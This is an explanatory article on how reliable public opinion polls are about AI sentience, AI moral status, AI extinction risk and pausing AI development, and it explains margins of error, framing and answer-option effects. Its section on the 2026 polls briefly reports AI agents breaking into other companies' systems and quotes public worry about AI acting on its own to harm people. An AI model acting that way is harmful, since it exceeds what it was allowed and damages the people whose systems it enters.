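# How much policymakers should trust public opinion surveys about AI moral status and AI risk

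## What do these surveys measure, and what could they be used for?

Surveys about artificial intelligence (AI) collect the public's views on what AI systems are like, what they might do to people, and what governments and companies should do about them. Most of the questions concern familiar worries such as jobs, privacy and deepfakes. Fewer concern whether some AI systems might deserve moral consideration or whether AI could cause harm on an enormous scale. Advocates and journalists quote the percentages when they argue about regulation. Economists and survey researchers were debating how much to trust such figures long before AI came up, because they had been asking people to put a value on things that aren't bought and sold, such as clean air or wilderness.

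Something has moral status if it counts morally for its own sake. Most people would grant this to a dog and deny it to a car, even though wrecking a car wrongs its owner. Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Subjective experience is broader and means having any point of view on the world. A system that saw colours but never enjoyed or suffered anything would have subjective experience without being sentient. Pollsters tend to use the word "consciousness", which usually means subjective experience. An AI catastrophe is very large-scale harm from AI, up to human extinction.

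The polling company YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 US adult citizens how likely it was that some AI systems "will eventually develop consciousness", without defining the word. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked about moral status in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. They gave 825 US adults a definition of subjective experience, then asked whether society should protect the welfare of AI systems that have it, for the systems' own sake. YouGov also asked how concerned people were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth".

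### The instruments

The cheapest survey method is a single poll question, which a company can add to a longer questionnaire and repeat for years. YouGov asked 20,810 adults its extinction question in April 2023 and was still asking it, in nearly the same words, three years later. Repeating the question shows trends, but every result in the series then depends on one choice of wording.

An agree/disagree battery is a list of statements that people rate on a common scale. Dreksler and colleagues showed each respondent seven statements, drawn at random from fourteen, about the risks and benefits of such systems and what developers and governments should do about them. Respondents answered on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", or chose "I don't know". *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) describes a repeated survey on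 AI, morality and sentience (AIMS) that also uses batteries. Averaging several related statements reduces the effect of peculiarities in any one of them. It does not remove acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, unless some of the statements are worded in the opposite direction.

In a vignette study, people judge a short described case whose details the researcher varies. Half the participants might read about a care robot that begs its owner not to switch it off, and the other half about the same robot without the plea. If participants are assigned a version at random, a difference in their answers that is too large to be due to chance must come from the plea. Vignette studies are a good way to find out what influences a judgement, but they are a poor guide to how common it is, because the average answer depends on which cases the researcher chose to write.

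Contingent valuation comes from environmental economics. The researcher describes a public good that no market sells and a way of paying for it, then asks whether the respondent would pay a given price. For AI, the good might be an inspectorate that cuts the yearly chance of some specified disaster from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000, paid for by a rise in household tax. Some respondents see a price of $20, others $80 or $300. The share who say yes should fall as the price rises. A person's willingness to pay is the most they would give up to get the good, and the median willingness to pay is the price at which half of respondents say yes.

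In a deliberative poll, a random sample of the population fills in a questionnaire, reads a balanced briefing, discusses it in moderated groups, and then fills in the questionnaire again. The second set of answers estimates what the public would think if it had looked into the issue, which may be quite different from what it thinks now.

When people answer questions in any of these instruments about what they would choose or pay, they give stated preferences. Economists infer revealed preferences from actual choices with something at stake, as when a family pays more for a house in cleaner air. Few such choices can be observed for AI moral status, so the evidence comes almost entirely from surveys. This is a problem because stated payments are prone to hypothetical bias, the gap between what people answer when nothing is at stake and what they choose when something is.

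### Beliefs, values and policies

A survey question about sentient AI can measure a belief about a fact (whether any AI system is sentient), a value (whether a sentient machine's suffering would matter) or a policy preference (whether governments should ban building such machines). People can combine these views in almost any way. Someone who thinks machine sentience is impossible may still hold that suffering would matter wherever it occurred, and someone who expects sentient machines within ten years may oppose a ban because they think another country would build them anyway.

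Answers about policy are the hardest to interpret because people with opposite values can support the same policy. Someone who supports a ban on sentient AI may want to protect the machines or may want to protect humanity from them. In the public sample of Dreksler and colleagues, 59% agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without it, so the second motive is probably common. A legislator who took support for a ban as sympathy for AI systems could be misreading a wish to protect people from them. In the same survey, 85% of the public agreed that developers should start on safeguards now, but the statement didn't specify what the risks were or who would bear them. Support also varied with who would act. The idea that developers should refuse to build AI with subjective experience had more supporters (41%) than opponents (31%), but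 a government ban had more opponents (41%) than supporters (31%).

Some questions mix the categories. YouGov asked whether AI systems should have any legal rights or protections if they become conscious. Someone might answer "no" because they think a machine's suffering would not matter, because they think it would matter but the law is the wrong way to address it, or because they reject the premise and have no other way to say so.

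### Four uses

Setting the agenda is the least demanding use of a survey. A committee deciding whether to hold hearings on AI risk needs to know roughly whether concern is widespread and whether it is growing. If the wording inflates the figure by the same amount every year, the trend is still accurate, but the level is too high. Comparisons with other worries are also unreliable unless the pollster asked about those too. When YouGov asked in 2023, at least four other possible causes of human extinction concerned more Americans than AI did.

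A second use is predicting whether people will comply with a policy or resist it. Suppose a government wants to forbid companion chatbots from claiming to have feelings. Knowing that most people mildly approve would do little to help it predict the reaction of the chatbots' most attached users, who are the ones who would evade the rule or protest against it. The survey has to measure how strongly people feel and what they would put up with.

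Weighing values in a decision is even more demanding, because a regulator comparing a safety rule's benefits with its drawbacks needs to know how much delay or expense the public would accept for a given reduction in risk. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". That question is better than most because it mentions a drawback. But it doesn't specify the size of the slowdown, so a respondent who would accept a month's delay gives the same answer as one who would accept ten years.

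When predicting votes, how highly people rank an issue matters a great deal, and the reasons for their opinions hardly matter. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% said human extinction from AI was likely and 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two, which leaves about 2% who did both. So about 7% of those who thought extinction was likely put AI in their top two, barely more than the 6% of all voters who did. A campaign manager could ignore the 27% figure, but the chair of a committee on catastrophic risk might reasonably take it as grounds for a hearing.

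### Sampling error and measurement error

Pollsters usually publish one number about accuracy, the margin of error. It covers sampling error, which is the chance difference between the sample and the population. It does not cover measurement error, which is the gap between the answer a person gives and what the researcher wanted to know.

If a share *p* of a random sample of *n* people gives some answer, the 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). It is widest when *p* is one half. For the 1,099 people in the 2026 poll:

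1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,099) = 0.0296, or about 3 percentage points.

In 95 out of 100 unweighted random samples of 1,099 people, the figure should be within 3 points of what the pollster would have got by asking everybody. YouGov reported a margin of 3.8 points because it weighted its sample. It counted some respondents as more than one person and others as less, so that the sample matched the population on characteristics such as age, education and past vote. Unequal weights make the estimate less precise. These had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.809, which by the usual approximation multiplies the variance by 1 + 0.809², or 1.65. The margin is multiplied by the square root of that, 1.29, and so rises from 2.96 to 3.8 points. The weighted sample is about as precise as an unweighted random sample of 660 people.

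Margins of error are wider for subgroups and for changes over time. *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), a guide from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), gives a margin of 6.9 points for a subgroup of 200. In YouGov (2025), concern about extinction rose from 37% in March to 43% in June, with a margin of about 4 points on the June poll. If the March poll had the same margin, the margin on the difference is √(4² + 4²), or 5.7 points, so the 6-point rise barely exceeds it. However, AAPOR holds that the margin of sampling error does not apply to opt-in panels, which are pools of people who signed up to take surveys, and YouGov draws its samples from one.

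The margin of error formula doesn't take the question into account. The margin would still be 3 points if respondents couldn't understand the question, if half of them clicked without reading, or if none of them would do in life what they said they would do in the survey. More interviews don't fix these problems, because they reduce sampling error but not bias, which is the amount by which the method misses on average. Total error is √(sampling error² + bias²). Suppose a loaded wording shifts answers by 10 points. With 1,099 respondents, the standard error is 1.5 points and the total error is 10.1. With 20,810 respondents, about nineteen times as many, the standard error drops to 0.35 points, but the total error only drops to 10.0.

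The bias in that example is a framing effect, a change in answers caused by changing a question's wording or context but not its substance. Framing effects are hard to isolate by comparing published polls. In September 2026, 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac University Poll they were concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, while 45% had told YouGov in the spring that they were concerned about AI ending the human race. Potentially threatening human survival is a weaker claim than ending the human race, so the questions differ in substance as well as wording. News of rogue AI agents also came out between the two polls. In addition, 18% in the YouGov poll chose "not sure", and excluding them raises the 45% to roughly 55%. Sampling error can explain only a small part of the 28-point gap, and the published figures do not show how much of the rest is due to each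 of these differences.

Elections are a rare case where a poll's total error can be measured, because the true result arrives soon afterward. Kennedy (2024), in *Building Trust Through More Realistic Expectations*, cites a review of 2020 election polls in which 55% missed by more than their stated margin. *Polling Uncertainty, Explained* covers 10,443 polls from 1998 to 2025, of which about 23% missed by more than the theoretical 95% margin, compared with an expected 5%. Some statisticians therefore suggest doubling the published margin. *Survey statistics total margin of error II* (2026) explains why that rule does not suit every survey, since careful random samples can do better and large opt-in samples can do far worse. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, would instead base the margin on the largest total error possible. Surveys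 about AI sentience have no equivalent of an election result to check against, so nobody can work out the right multiplier for them from past misses.

### Checking a measure without a right answer

Researchers can still test a question indirectly, for example by checking whether it agrees with other measures of the same thing. Dreksler and colleagues asked for forecasts of AI subjective experience in two ways. They gave some people a year and asked for the probability, and gave others a probability and asked for the year. Overall, the median forecasts did not differ significantly, but the long-range forecasts conflicted. Under the first method, the typical member of the public put the chance at 60% by 2100, while under the second, they expected it to reach 90% by 2075. The second method offered no way to answer "never", which may be why. Another test is whether different samples give similar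 answers. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that the AIMS survey found substantially different attitudes in a nationally representative sample and among users of Prolific, a recruitment website, although the Prolific sample closely matched the census on age and sex.

Another test is whether answers change only when they should, and do change then. Economists' scope tests check whether stated value rises with the amount of the good on offer. People who would pay $50 to halve a risk should be willing to pay more to remove it. On moral status, respondents should show more concern for a machine described as able to suffer than for one described as unable to. If they would protect a spreadsheet as readily as a sentient robot, the question is measuring general kindness, or a wish to look kind.

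The hardest test of survey answers about AI catastrophe is whether they relate to how people vote, what they give money to and which rules they obey. The issue ranking in Jain's poll does not settle this, because it is also self-reported. Behaviour is an imperfect measure too, because a voter who fears AI may vote the same way as one who does not care if no candidate proposes to do anything about it.

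## How firm are answers about AI sentience and rights?

The AIMS survey is a good place to start because its questions have hardly changed since 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, has put them to five separate samples of US adults: 1,232 in late 2021, 1,169 in spring 2023, 1,099 in late 2024, 1,151 in November 2025 and 1,344 in November 2026. *Americans Don’t Think Sentient AI Should Have Rights, Increasingly Hate It* (Gault, 2026) reports that the institute's stated goal is to expand humanity's "moral circle", the set of beings that people think deserve moral consideration. That goal is a reason to read the questions closely, although the results have been moving against it.

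### Five waves of one questionnaire

*Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022) defines sentience for respondents as "the capacity to have positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering". Respondents then rate statements on a six-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral midpoint, or choose "No opinion". Questions about what exists now, such as whether any current AI is sentient, offer "yes", "no" and "not sure".

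The 2026 figures below come from Gault and from Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026).

| Answer | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Some current AI is sentient | 18% | 17% |
| Sentient AIs deserve respect | 75% | 64% |
| Sentient AIs belong in the moral circle | 48% | 37% |
| Support welfare standards for sentient AIs | 59% | 51% |
| Support a global ban on developing sentient AI | 58% | 69% |

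The institute puts the margin of error at about 3 points per wave, so the margin on a change between two waves is about 4 points. Belief in current sentience has therefore not changed measurably, but the other four answers have. Most of the change came after the second wave. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023) compared the second wave with the first and found only 9 of 93 differences statistically significant. The changes on respect, welfare standards and the ban were not among them.

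A bias distorts a trend only if it changes over time. The AIMS trends make it unlikely that Americans have simply become more willing to agree with any survey statement, because support for a ban rose by 11 points while agreement about respect fell by 11. A growing tendency to agree would have pushed both up.

It is harder to rule out a change in what the words bring to mind, which can happen even when the wording stays fixed. In 2021 many respondents probably pictured a robot from a film when they read "robots/AIs". By 2026 they had used chatbots, and Jacy Reese Anthis, who co-founded the institute, told Gault that AI "is no longer just science fiction for people". Some of the decline in respect may reflect a different picture of the machine rather than a different view of what sentient beings deserve.

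Several survey waves can also reveal reversals that a comparison of only the first and last would miss. More people credited AI with emotions and feelings in 2023 than in 2021, but by 2026 the figures had fallen back to their 2021 levels.

Press reports can undo the benefit of fixed wording by rephrasing the survey statements. Gault wrote that more than 82% of respondents believed sentient machines will be harmful to humans, up from 69% in 2021. The AIMS statements about harm are about robots and AIs in general, sentient or not, and the wording is only that they "may be harmful". A policymaker who needs the figure should look up the survey statement it comes from.

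### Leaving out "No opinion"

Pauketat and colleagues calculate the AIMS agreement percentages by adding up the three kinds of agreement and dividing by the number of people who gave an opinion, not the number who took the survey.

Suppose 480 of 1,000 respondents agree with a statement, 320 disagree and 200 choose "No opinion". Support is 48% of the full sample, but excluding the 200 raises it to 60% (480/800), which a headline writer can report as a majority. If 100 of those 200 have decided by the next survey wave that they disagree, the 60% figure falls by 7 points to 53% (480/900), even though no supporter has changed their mind.

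In 2021, an average of about 15% of respondents chose "No opinion" on the three statements that included the ban on sentient AI, and 17% to 18% did so on the groups of statements about respect, welfare standards and rights. The average was 4% on similar statements about animals. The 58% support for the ban in 2021 excludes people with no opinion. If 15% had no opinion on the ban, about 49% of the whole sample supported it, so it probably didn't have a majority. At the same rate, the 69% support in 2026 would be about 59% of the whole sample, which is a majority.

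The same arithmetic can test the fall in agreement on the respect question. In 2021, 17% gave no opinion, so the 75% agreement among the rest was about 62% of everyone. For agreement to fall to the 64% reported in 2026 without any loss of supporters, the "No opinion" share would have had to shrink to about 3%, with everyone who left it disagreeing. That is possible but not very plausible, so at least some people who would once have agreed probably now don't.

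Whether to count people without an opinion depends on what the results are for. Leaving them out makes sense for predicting a referendum in which they would stay at home. But if the aim is to describe what the public wants, leaving them out hides the many people who are undecided on this subject.

### Majority or minority for a ban?

In the May 2024 survey by Dreksler and colleagues, 41% opposed a government ban and 31% supported one. About six months later, 66% of the AIMS sample supported a ban on sentient AI. A legislator could claim public support for or against a ban by choosing which survey to cite.

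| | AIMS, late 2024 | Dreksler and colleagues, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | "I support a global ban on the development of sentience in robots/AIs" | "Governments should ban the development and deployment of AI systems with subjective experience" |
| Definition | Positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering | Experiencing the world from a single point of view, including perceiving and feeling |
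| Scale | Six points, no midpoint | Five points, with "neither agree nor disagree" |
| People without a view | "No opinion", left out of the percentage | "I don't know", counted in the percentage |
| Recruitment | Ipsos | Prolific |
| Agree | 66% | 31% |

Recruitment accounts for part of the 35-point gap. Pauketat and colleagues also ran the 2024 AIMS questions on Prolific, where 57% supported the ban. That leaves a 26-point gap between two samples that were both recruited on Prolific.

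The answer options can account for much of the rest. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, 21% chose the midpoint and 7% chose "I don't know". Excluding the "I don't know" answers raises support from 31% to 34%, and excluding the midpoint as well raises it to 43% (31 of the remaining 72). The 43% figure is the right one to compare with AIMS, whose scale has no midpoint, if the people who chose the midpoint would otherwise have picked "No opinion" or split in the same proportions as everyone else. If all of them had leaned towards the ban, support would have been 56%, almost exactly the AIMS figure. The missing midpoint could therefore explain the whole remaining gap, but only if nearly everyone who chose it leaned towards the ban. The more moderate guess of 43% leaves around 14 points for other causes.

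Wording is probably one reason the results differ. A global ban is easier to support than a ban by unspecified governments, because people needn't worry that another country will build the systems anyway. The definitions also differ. AIMS respondents had just read about happiness and suffering, while the definition of subjective experience also covers seeing and hearing. Someone might want to ban machines that can suffer but not machines that can only see. But both definitions mention feelings, and many respondents may not have noticed the difference.

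The surrounding statements may matter more. Six of the twelve AIMS statements about practical measures begin with "I support a global ban", and most of the others propose ways to protect sentient AIs. Respondents worried about human safety had hardly any way to say so except by supporting bans. Dreksler and colleagues drew their statements from a list that included milder measures, and 66% of the public agreed that governments should pass regulation now. People may feel less need to support a ban when they can support regulation instead.

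Timing explains little of the 14-point difference. AIMS support rose from 62% in 2023 to 66% in late 2024, which suggests a change of only a point or two over the six months between the surveys. Nobody has varied the midpoint, the word "global" and the neighbouring statements one at a time in the same sample, so we don't know how much each contributes.

Policymakers should not read even the 69% in 2026 as sympathy for machines. Pauketat and colleagues found that respondents' support in 2021 for bans on sentient AI, AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids was uncorrelated with their moral consideration of sentient AIs, but rose with how threatening they thought AI was. Later work summarised by the Sentience Institute also links support for strong restrictions, including a ban on developing AI sentience, to perceived risk and to trust in government, the AI industry and AI systems.

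### Asking for a chance or asking for a year

Forecasts of AI sentience also depend on how the question is asked. Dreksler and colleagues gave about half the public sample set dates and asked for the chance that an AI system with subjective experience would exist. The median answers were 5% that one existed in 2024, 30% by 2034 and 60% by 2100. They gave the rest set probabilities and asked for the dates. The median answers were 2030 for a 10% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2075 for 90%.

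The two forecasts are reasonably consistent around 2050, since a 50% chance by then falls between 30% by 2034 and 60% by 2100. But they conflict for later dates, because the chance that someone has built such a system by a given date can't fall from 90% by 2075 to 60% by 2100.

Another question in the survey shows how much the missing "never" option could matter. When Dreksler and colleagues asked all respondents for the chance that no AI system would ever have subjective experience, the public's median was 25%. Someone who answers 25% or more can't consistently put the chance of AI subjective experience by any date above 75%, so they have no correct year to enter for 90%. At least half the public sample was in this position, but most respondents entered a year anyway.

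The AI researchers' answers fit this explanation. Dreksler and colleagues emailed researchers who had published at leading machine learning venues, and 582 took part, about 6% of those who received the invitation. Their median chance of "never" was only 10%, which is just low enough to allow a 90% forecast. If the missing option causes the conflict, the conflict should be smaller for them, and it is. When asked for the probability by 2100, they gave a median of 70%. When asked for the year by which the probability would reach 90%, they gave a median of 2100.

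The lack of a significant difference between the median forecasts offers only limited reassurance. Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each respondent's three answers and compared the years at which the curves crossed 50%. The raw answers already agreed at that point, so the test does not resolve the conflict over the 90% forecasts. The researchers also had to leave out 109 respondents, about 9%, because none of the four types of curve they tried matched those respondents' answers.

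Even when people are asked in the same way, their forecasts vary widely, and the overall forecast can depend on which average is used. Asked for the probability by 2100, a quarter of the public put it at 24% or lower and another quarter put it at 95% or higher. Asked for the year by which the probability would reach 90%, the public gave a median of 2075 but a mean of 2282, because some people entered years in the far future.

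AIMS shows the same sensitivity with simpler questions. In 2021, Pauketat and colleagues asked whether AI sentience could ever be possible, how likely it was within 100 years, and how many years away it was. Answers to the first question were split between "yes", "no" and "not sure". Yet most people thought sentience was likely within 100 years, and most of those who gave a number of years expected it within 20. The last question left out people who thought sentience would never happen, and it had no "not sure" option. In late 2024, 40% still chose "not sure" when asked whether sentient AI was possible.

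### Traits and comparisons

Answers about moral status depend partly on what the machine is like. Dreksler and colleagues asked whether society should protect the welfare of various groups for their own sake. Public support was about twice as high for AI systems with subjective experience (43% agreed, 32% disagreed) as for those without it (22% agreed, 53% disagreed). The 22% figure is puzzling, since it is unclear what welfare a system without experiences could have. Some respondents may have been thinking of the systems' usefulness to people, and others may agree with protecting almost anything.

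The public draws few distinctions among the traits that might entitle an entity to moral consideration. Dreksler and colleagues asked how much each of eight capacities contributed to such a claim, from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("a great deal"). The public's average ratings ranged from 2.35 for intelligence to 2.87 for self-awareness. The capacity for pleasure and suffering scored 2.76, just above free will. AI researchers separated the traits much more sharply, rating intelligence 1.58 and pleasure and suffering 2.92. People may really think that many capacities matter about equally, but they may also have given similar ratings to every item on an unfamiliar list.

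Respondents in these comparisons saw the cases side by side, which invites them to draw a contrast, unlike a vignette study. *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence* (Martínez and Winter, 2021) reports that earlier research found people give more moral consideration to an AI described as able to feel, and examines whether this extends to the law.

In one survey, 1,061 US adults rated how much the legal system should protect the welfare of nine groups, on a scale from 0 to 100. Sentient AI averaged 50, compared with 85 for the environment, 73 for animals, and 63 for people who will live more than a century from now. Only corporations scored lower, at 48. Respondents rated the current legal protection of sentient AI at 24. The same data could therefore be reported as showing that Americans want about twice as much protection for sentient AI as they think it has, or that they want less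 for it than for almost every other group on the list.

Martínez and Winter also asked which groups include at least some "persons" whom the law should protect. One third said this of sentient AI, the lowest share for any group. But 54% said it of the environment, which the survey had just described as rivers, trees or nature itself, so many respondents can't have been using "person" in its legal or everyday sense. We can therefore learn something from AI's low ranking, but not from the percentage who would grant it legal personhood.

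The kind of AI also makes a difference, though a smaller one. AIMS respondents rated their moral concern for eleven kinds, from factory robots to exact digital copies of human brains, and the brain copies were among those that received more concern. In 2021 the kind of AI accounted for about 5% of the variation in these ratings. By the same measure, whether a statement was about sentient AI, animals or the environment accounted for 24% of the variation in answers about who belongs in the moral circle. The two questions differ, but the results suggest that moral concern depends more on whether something is an AI than on which kind of AI it is.

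### Findings that survive a change of question

Only a minority of people believe today's AI is sentient, however researchers ask the question. In the late 2024 AIMS wave, 17% of the Ipsos sample answered "yes", 45% "no" and 38% "not sure", while 11% of the Prolific sample answered "yes". Dreksler and colleagues asked for a probability, and the public's median answer was 5%. The size of the minority is less certain because many people are unsure and could move either way.

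Sentient AI ranks far below animals and the environment on every scale. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, 91% of respondents wanted society to protect animals' welfare for their own sake, more than twice the share who wanted the same for AI systems with subjective experience. The ranking also held for the 0-to-100 ratings of legal protection and for the AIMS statements about the moral circle. The gap is too large for any plausible change in wording to close.

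Opinion also leans consistently against building such systems. Dreksler and colleagues found that 41% of the public wanted governments to discourage their development, while 24% wanted governments to encourage it. Similarly, 44% thought developers should actively try to avoid building them, and 27% thought developers should try to build them. Support for an outright ban can be a minority or a clear majority, depending on the answer options and the neighbouring statements in the survey. A committee could rely on the finding that the public is cautious and has become more so since 2021, but not on majority support for any particular ban.

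Support for "AI rights" has no stable level because the phrase covers too many things. In the 2026 AIMS wave, 31% of respondents with an opinion supported legal rights for sentient AI. Dreksler and colleagues asked about systems that respondents were confident had subjective experience, and found 36% support for some civil and political rights, 48% for legal protection from harm and 55% for the kind of care that people give their pets. A larger share, 77%, agreed that such systems should be accountable for their actions. In the 2021 AIMS wave, three quarters of respondents with an opinion agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect, but only about a quarter thought AI welfare was among the world's most important social issues. None of these percentages measure whether people would give anything up for the sake of an AI.

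## How firm are answers about AI catastrophe and slowing AI?

In April 2023, two polls on whether AI might wipe out humanity gave very different impressions of American opinion. YouGov (2023) found that 46% were at least somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. Eleven days later, the think tank Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 adults several questions on the same subject. Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, estimated that 9% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years, and that 4% would pick it as the most likely cause of extinction. Both polls were competent, so an advocate could accurately quote the 46% and a sceptic the 4%.

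### Concern, likelihood and ranking

The word "concerned" is ambiguous. Elsey and Moss point out that people might answer according to how likely they think extinction is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel about it. Someone who puts the chance at 1% could reasonably be very concerned, because the outcome would be so terrible. The same person might rarely think about it, and most people in the Rethink Priorities poll reported little day-to-day worry about AI.

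Asking about likelihood removes some of the ambiguity, but the answer then depends on the time limit. In a follow-up poll of 1,000 citizens in April 2023, YouGov set no limit, and 44% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would end the human race. When Elsey and Moss of Rethink Priorities asked about specific periods, 22% thought extinction at least moderately likely within 50 years, and 9% within ten. The same people answered both questions on the same scale, so the difference must come from the time limit. The time limit may not explain the gap between 44% and 22%, because Rethink Priorities also offered "slightly likely", which would have suited some of the people who told YouGov "somewhat likely".

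Questions that ask people to rank risks give the lowest figures for AI. In the Rethink Priorities poll, 42% picked nuclear war as the most likely cause of extinction and 4% picked AI. That 4% leaves out anyone who thought AI extinction was likely but nuclear war was more likely. The figures also depend on how many causes people can select. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) allowed up to three, and 26% included a pandemic, compared with 8% when Rethink Priorities allowed only one. The lists and dates differed too, but people's second and third choices probably account for most of the gap.

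Naming a specific cause of human extinction seems to raise concern. Early in its follow-up poll, YouGov found that 43% were concerned about the human race ending from any cause. Later in the same poll, 46% were concerned about AI ending the human race and 66% about nuclear weapons doing so. These answers are inconsistent, because anyone worried about extinction by nuclear weapons is worried about extinction. A more recent YouGov survey found 41% concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. AI is a technology, so this figure should be at least as high as the figure for AI, which was 45% in the spring of 2026.

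The 46% figure nevertheless held when YouGov changed the context of the question. In the first poll, YouGov asked about extinction right after a question that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", and critics suspected that this had primed people. In the follow-up, it moved the "profound risks" question later, listed AI among nine possible causes of extinction, and let people say that extinction by AI was impossible, which 10% did. Concern was again 46%, but policymakers still can't tell which kind of concern people had in mind.

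### Four versions of a pause

The critics were worried about a question on an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. YouGov (2023) told people that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter, and 69% supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. In the follow-up poll, YouGov randomly assigned people to one of three wordings, and Rethink Priorities wrote a fourth.

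| Version | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov: no mention of the letter | 58% | 22% |
| YouGov: the letter and its warning | 61% | 19% |
| YouGov: the letter, its warning and critics' reply | 60% | 20% |
| Rethink Priorities: "some" technology leaders for, others against | 51% | 25% |

(Elsey and Moss cite the 58%, while YouGov's own article gives 57%.)

YouGov concluded that wording had little effect, but its test was so small that it could rule out little more than an enormous effect. About 333 people saw each version, so the margin of error is 5.3 points on each figure and about 7.5 points on the difference between two versions. The letter might have raised support by 10 points or not at all.

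Support changed more where the wording stayed the same. The version with the letter and its warning got 69% in the first poll and 61% in the follow-up, a drop unlikely to be due to chance alone. By then the letter was older news, and YouGov was asking about the pause after extinction instead of before it. The new question order doesn't obviously explain the drop, because thinking about extinction might be expected to make a pause more popular.

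Rethink Priorities found the lowest support, at 51%. Its neutral option can't explain much of the gap, because 24% took no side in its poll and about 20% took none in YouGov's balanced version. Elsey and Moss attribute the lower support to their more even-handed wording. Recruiting through Prolific may also have lowered support. In the AIMS survey, support for a ban on sentient AI was 9 points lower among Prolific participants than in a nationally representative sample. Elsey and Moss adjusted their results statistically to match the population, which should have reduced any such effect.

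Supporters outnumbered opponents by at least two to one in all four versions. Policymakers can safely rely on that lead, but the claim that a majority wanted a pause is shakier, because 51% is only about a point above half.

Other findings from early 2023 were much less robust, including those on whether Americans were optimistic about AI. Elsey and Moss cite a Monmouth University poll in which 9% expected AI to do more good than harm and 41% expected more harm than good. In their own poll for Rethink Priorities, about two months later, 48% expected more good and 31% more harm. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have made people imagine something hostile. The Rethink Priorities poll also offered more levels of good and harm as answers.

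### The polls of September and October 2026

By September 2026, AI agents had broken into other companies' systems and the heads of leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Several pollsters asked about both the danger and the pace. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a poll of 2,064 adults that Public First ran for Politico. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) covers a poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the survey organisation NORC. Two more polls appear in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) and YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Quotation marks in the table show wording given by the pollster or the press report.

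| Poll | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Politico | How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | "Almost certain" 17%, "significant" 20%, moderate 26% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Concern that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | Very concerned 38%, somewhat concerned 35% |
| CBS News | Do you worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people? | Most do |
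| YouGov | Concern about AI causing the end of humanity | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives |
| Politico | AI is "good enough" and development should pause to reduce risks, or it should continue because of the benefits | Pause 48%, continue 31% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Four options, including "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated" | Stop 30%, slow down 47% |
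| CBS News | Should AI development slow down or stop? | Slow down but not stop |
| AP-NORC | Is AI developing "too fast", "about right" or "too slow"? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |

The Politico figures add up to 63%, which Common Dreams reported under the headline *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). But Politico asked how large the risk was, and someone can see a moderate risk without fearing it. Without the "moderate" answers, the figure is 37%.

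Many of the people in Quinnipiac's 73% may not have been thinking of AI acting by itself. When asked which concerned them more, 52% of respondents chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. A committee that took the 73% as a mandate to work on loss of control would overlook the threat that worried most respondents more.

Polls on the pace of AI differ mainly in how many people want to stop. Politico found 48% for a pause, while Quinnipiac found 30% for stopping until safety can be evaluated. Quinnipiac also offered slowing down, which was the most popular choice. Politico didn't, so some people who want AI to go more slowly probably chose the pause as the closest option. In 2023, YouGov's polls found around 60% support for a pause, but the 48% doesn't mean support has fallen, because the earlier pause was for six months and covered only some kinds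 of AI.

In the Quinnipiac poll, 77% chose one of the two slower options, compared with 64% in the AP-NORC poll who thought AI was developing too fast. But AP-NORC asked about the present speed and let people say it was about right, and someone fairly comfortable with that speed could still want companies to wait for safety checks. Together, the polls are good evidence that most Americans want AI to develop more slowly, but they don't reliably show how many would halt it.

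### What repeated questions show

None of this shows whether the events of 2026 changed anyone's mind, because most of the questions have no earlier results for comparison. Pollsters have asked three questions in the same words for several years. YouGov asks the extinction question, Pew Research Center (2026) asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited, and Gallup (2026) asks whether AI does more harm than good.

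| Question | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov: concerned that AI will end the human race | | 46% (April), 43% (November) | 36% (November–December) | 37% (March), 43% (June) | 45% (spring) |
| Pew: more concerned than excited | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Gallup: more harm than good | | 40% | | 31% | 39% |

In YouGov's surveys, concern about extinction fell by about 10 points and then recovered, and both changes are too large to be sampling error. A journalist could correctly report a 9-point rise by comparing spring 2026 with late 2024, or no change by comparing it with April 2023. The low point comes from a survey of 1,110 adults reported by MarketingProfs. Answers to Gallup's question followed a similar pattern.

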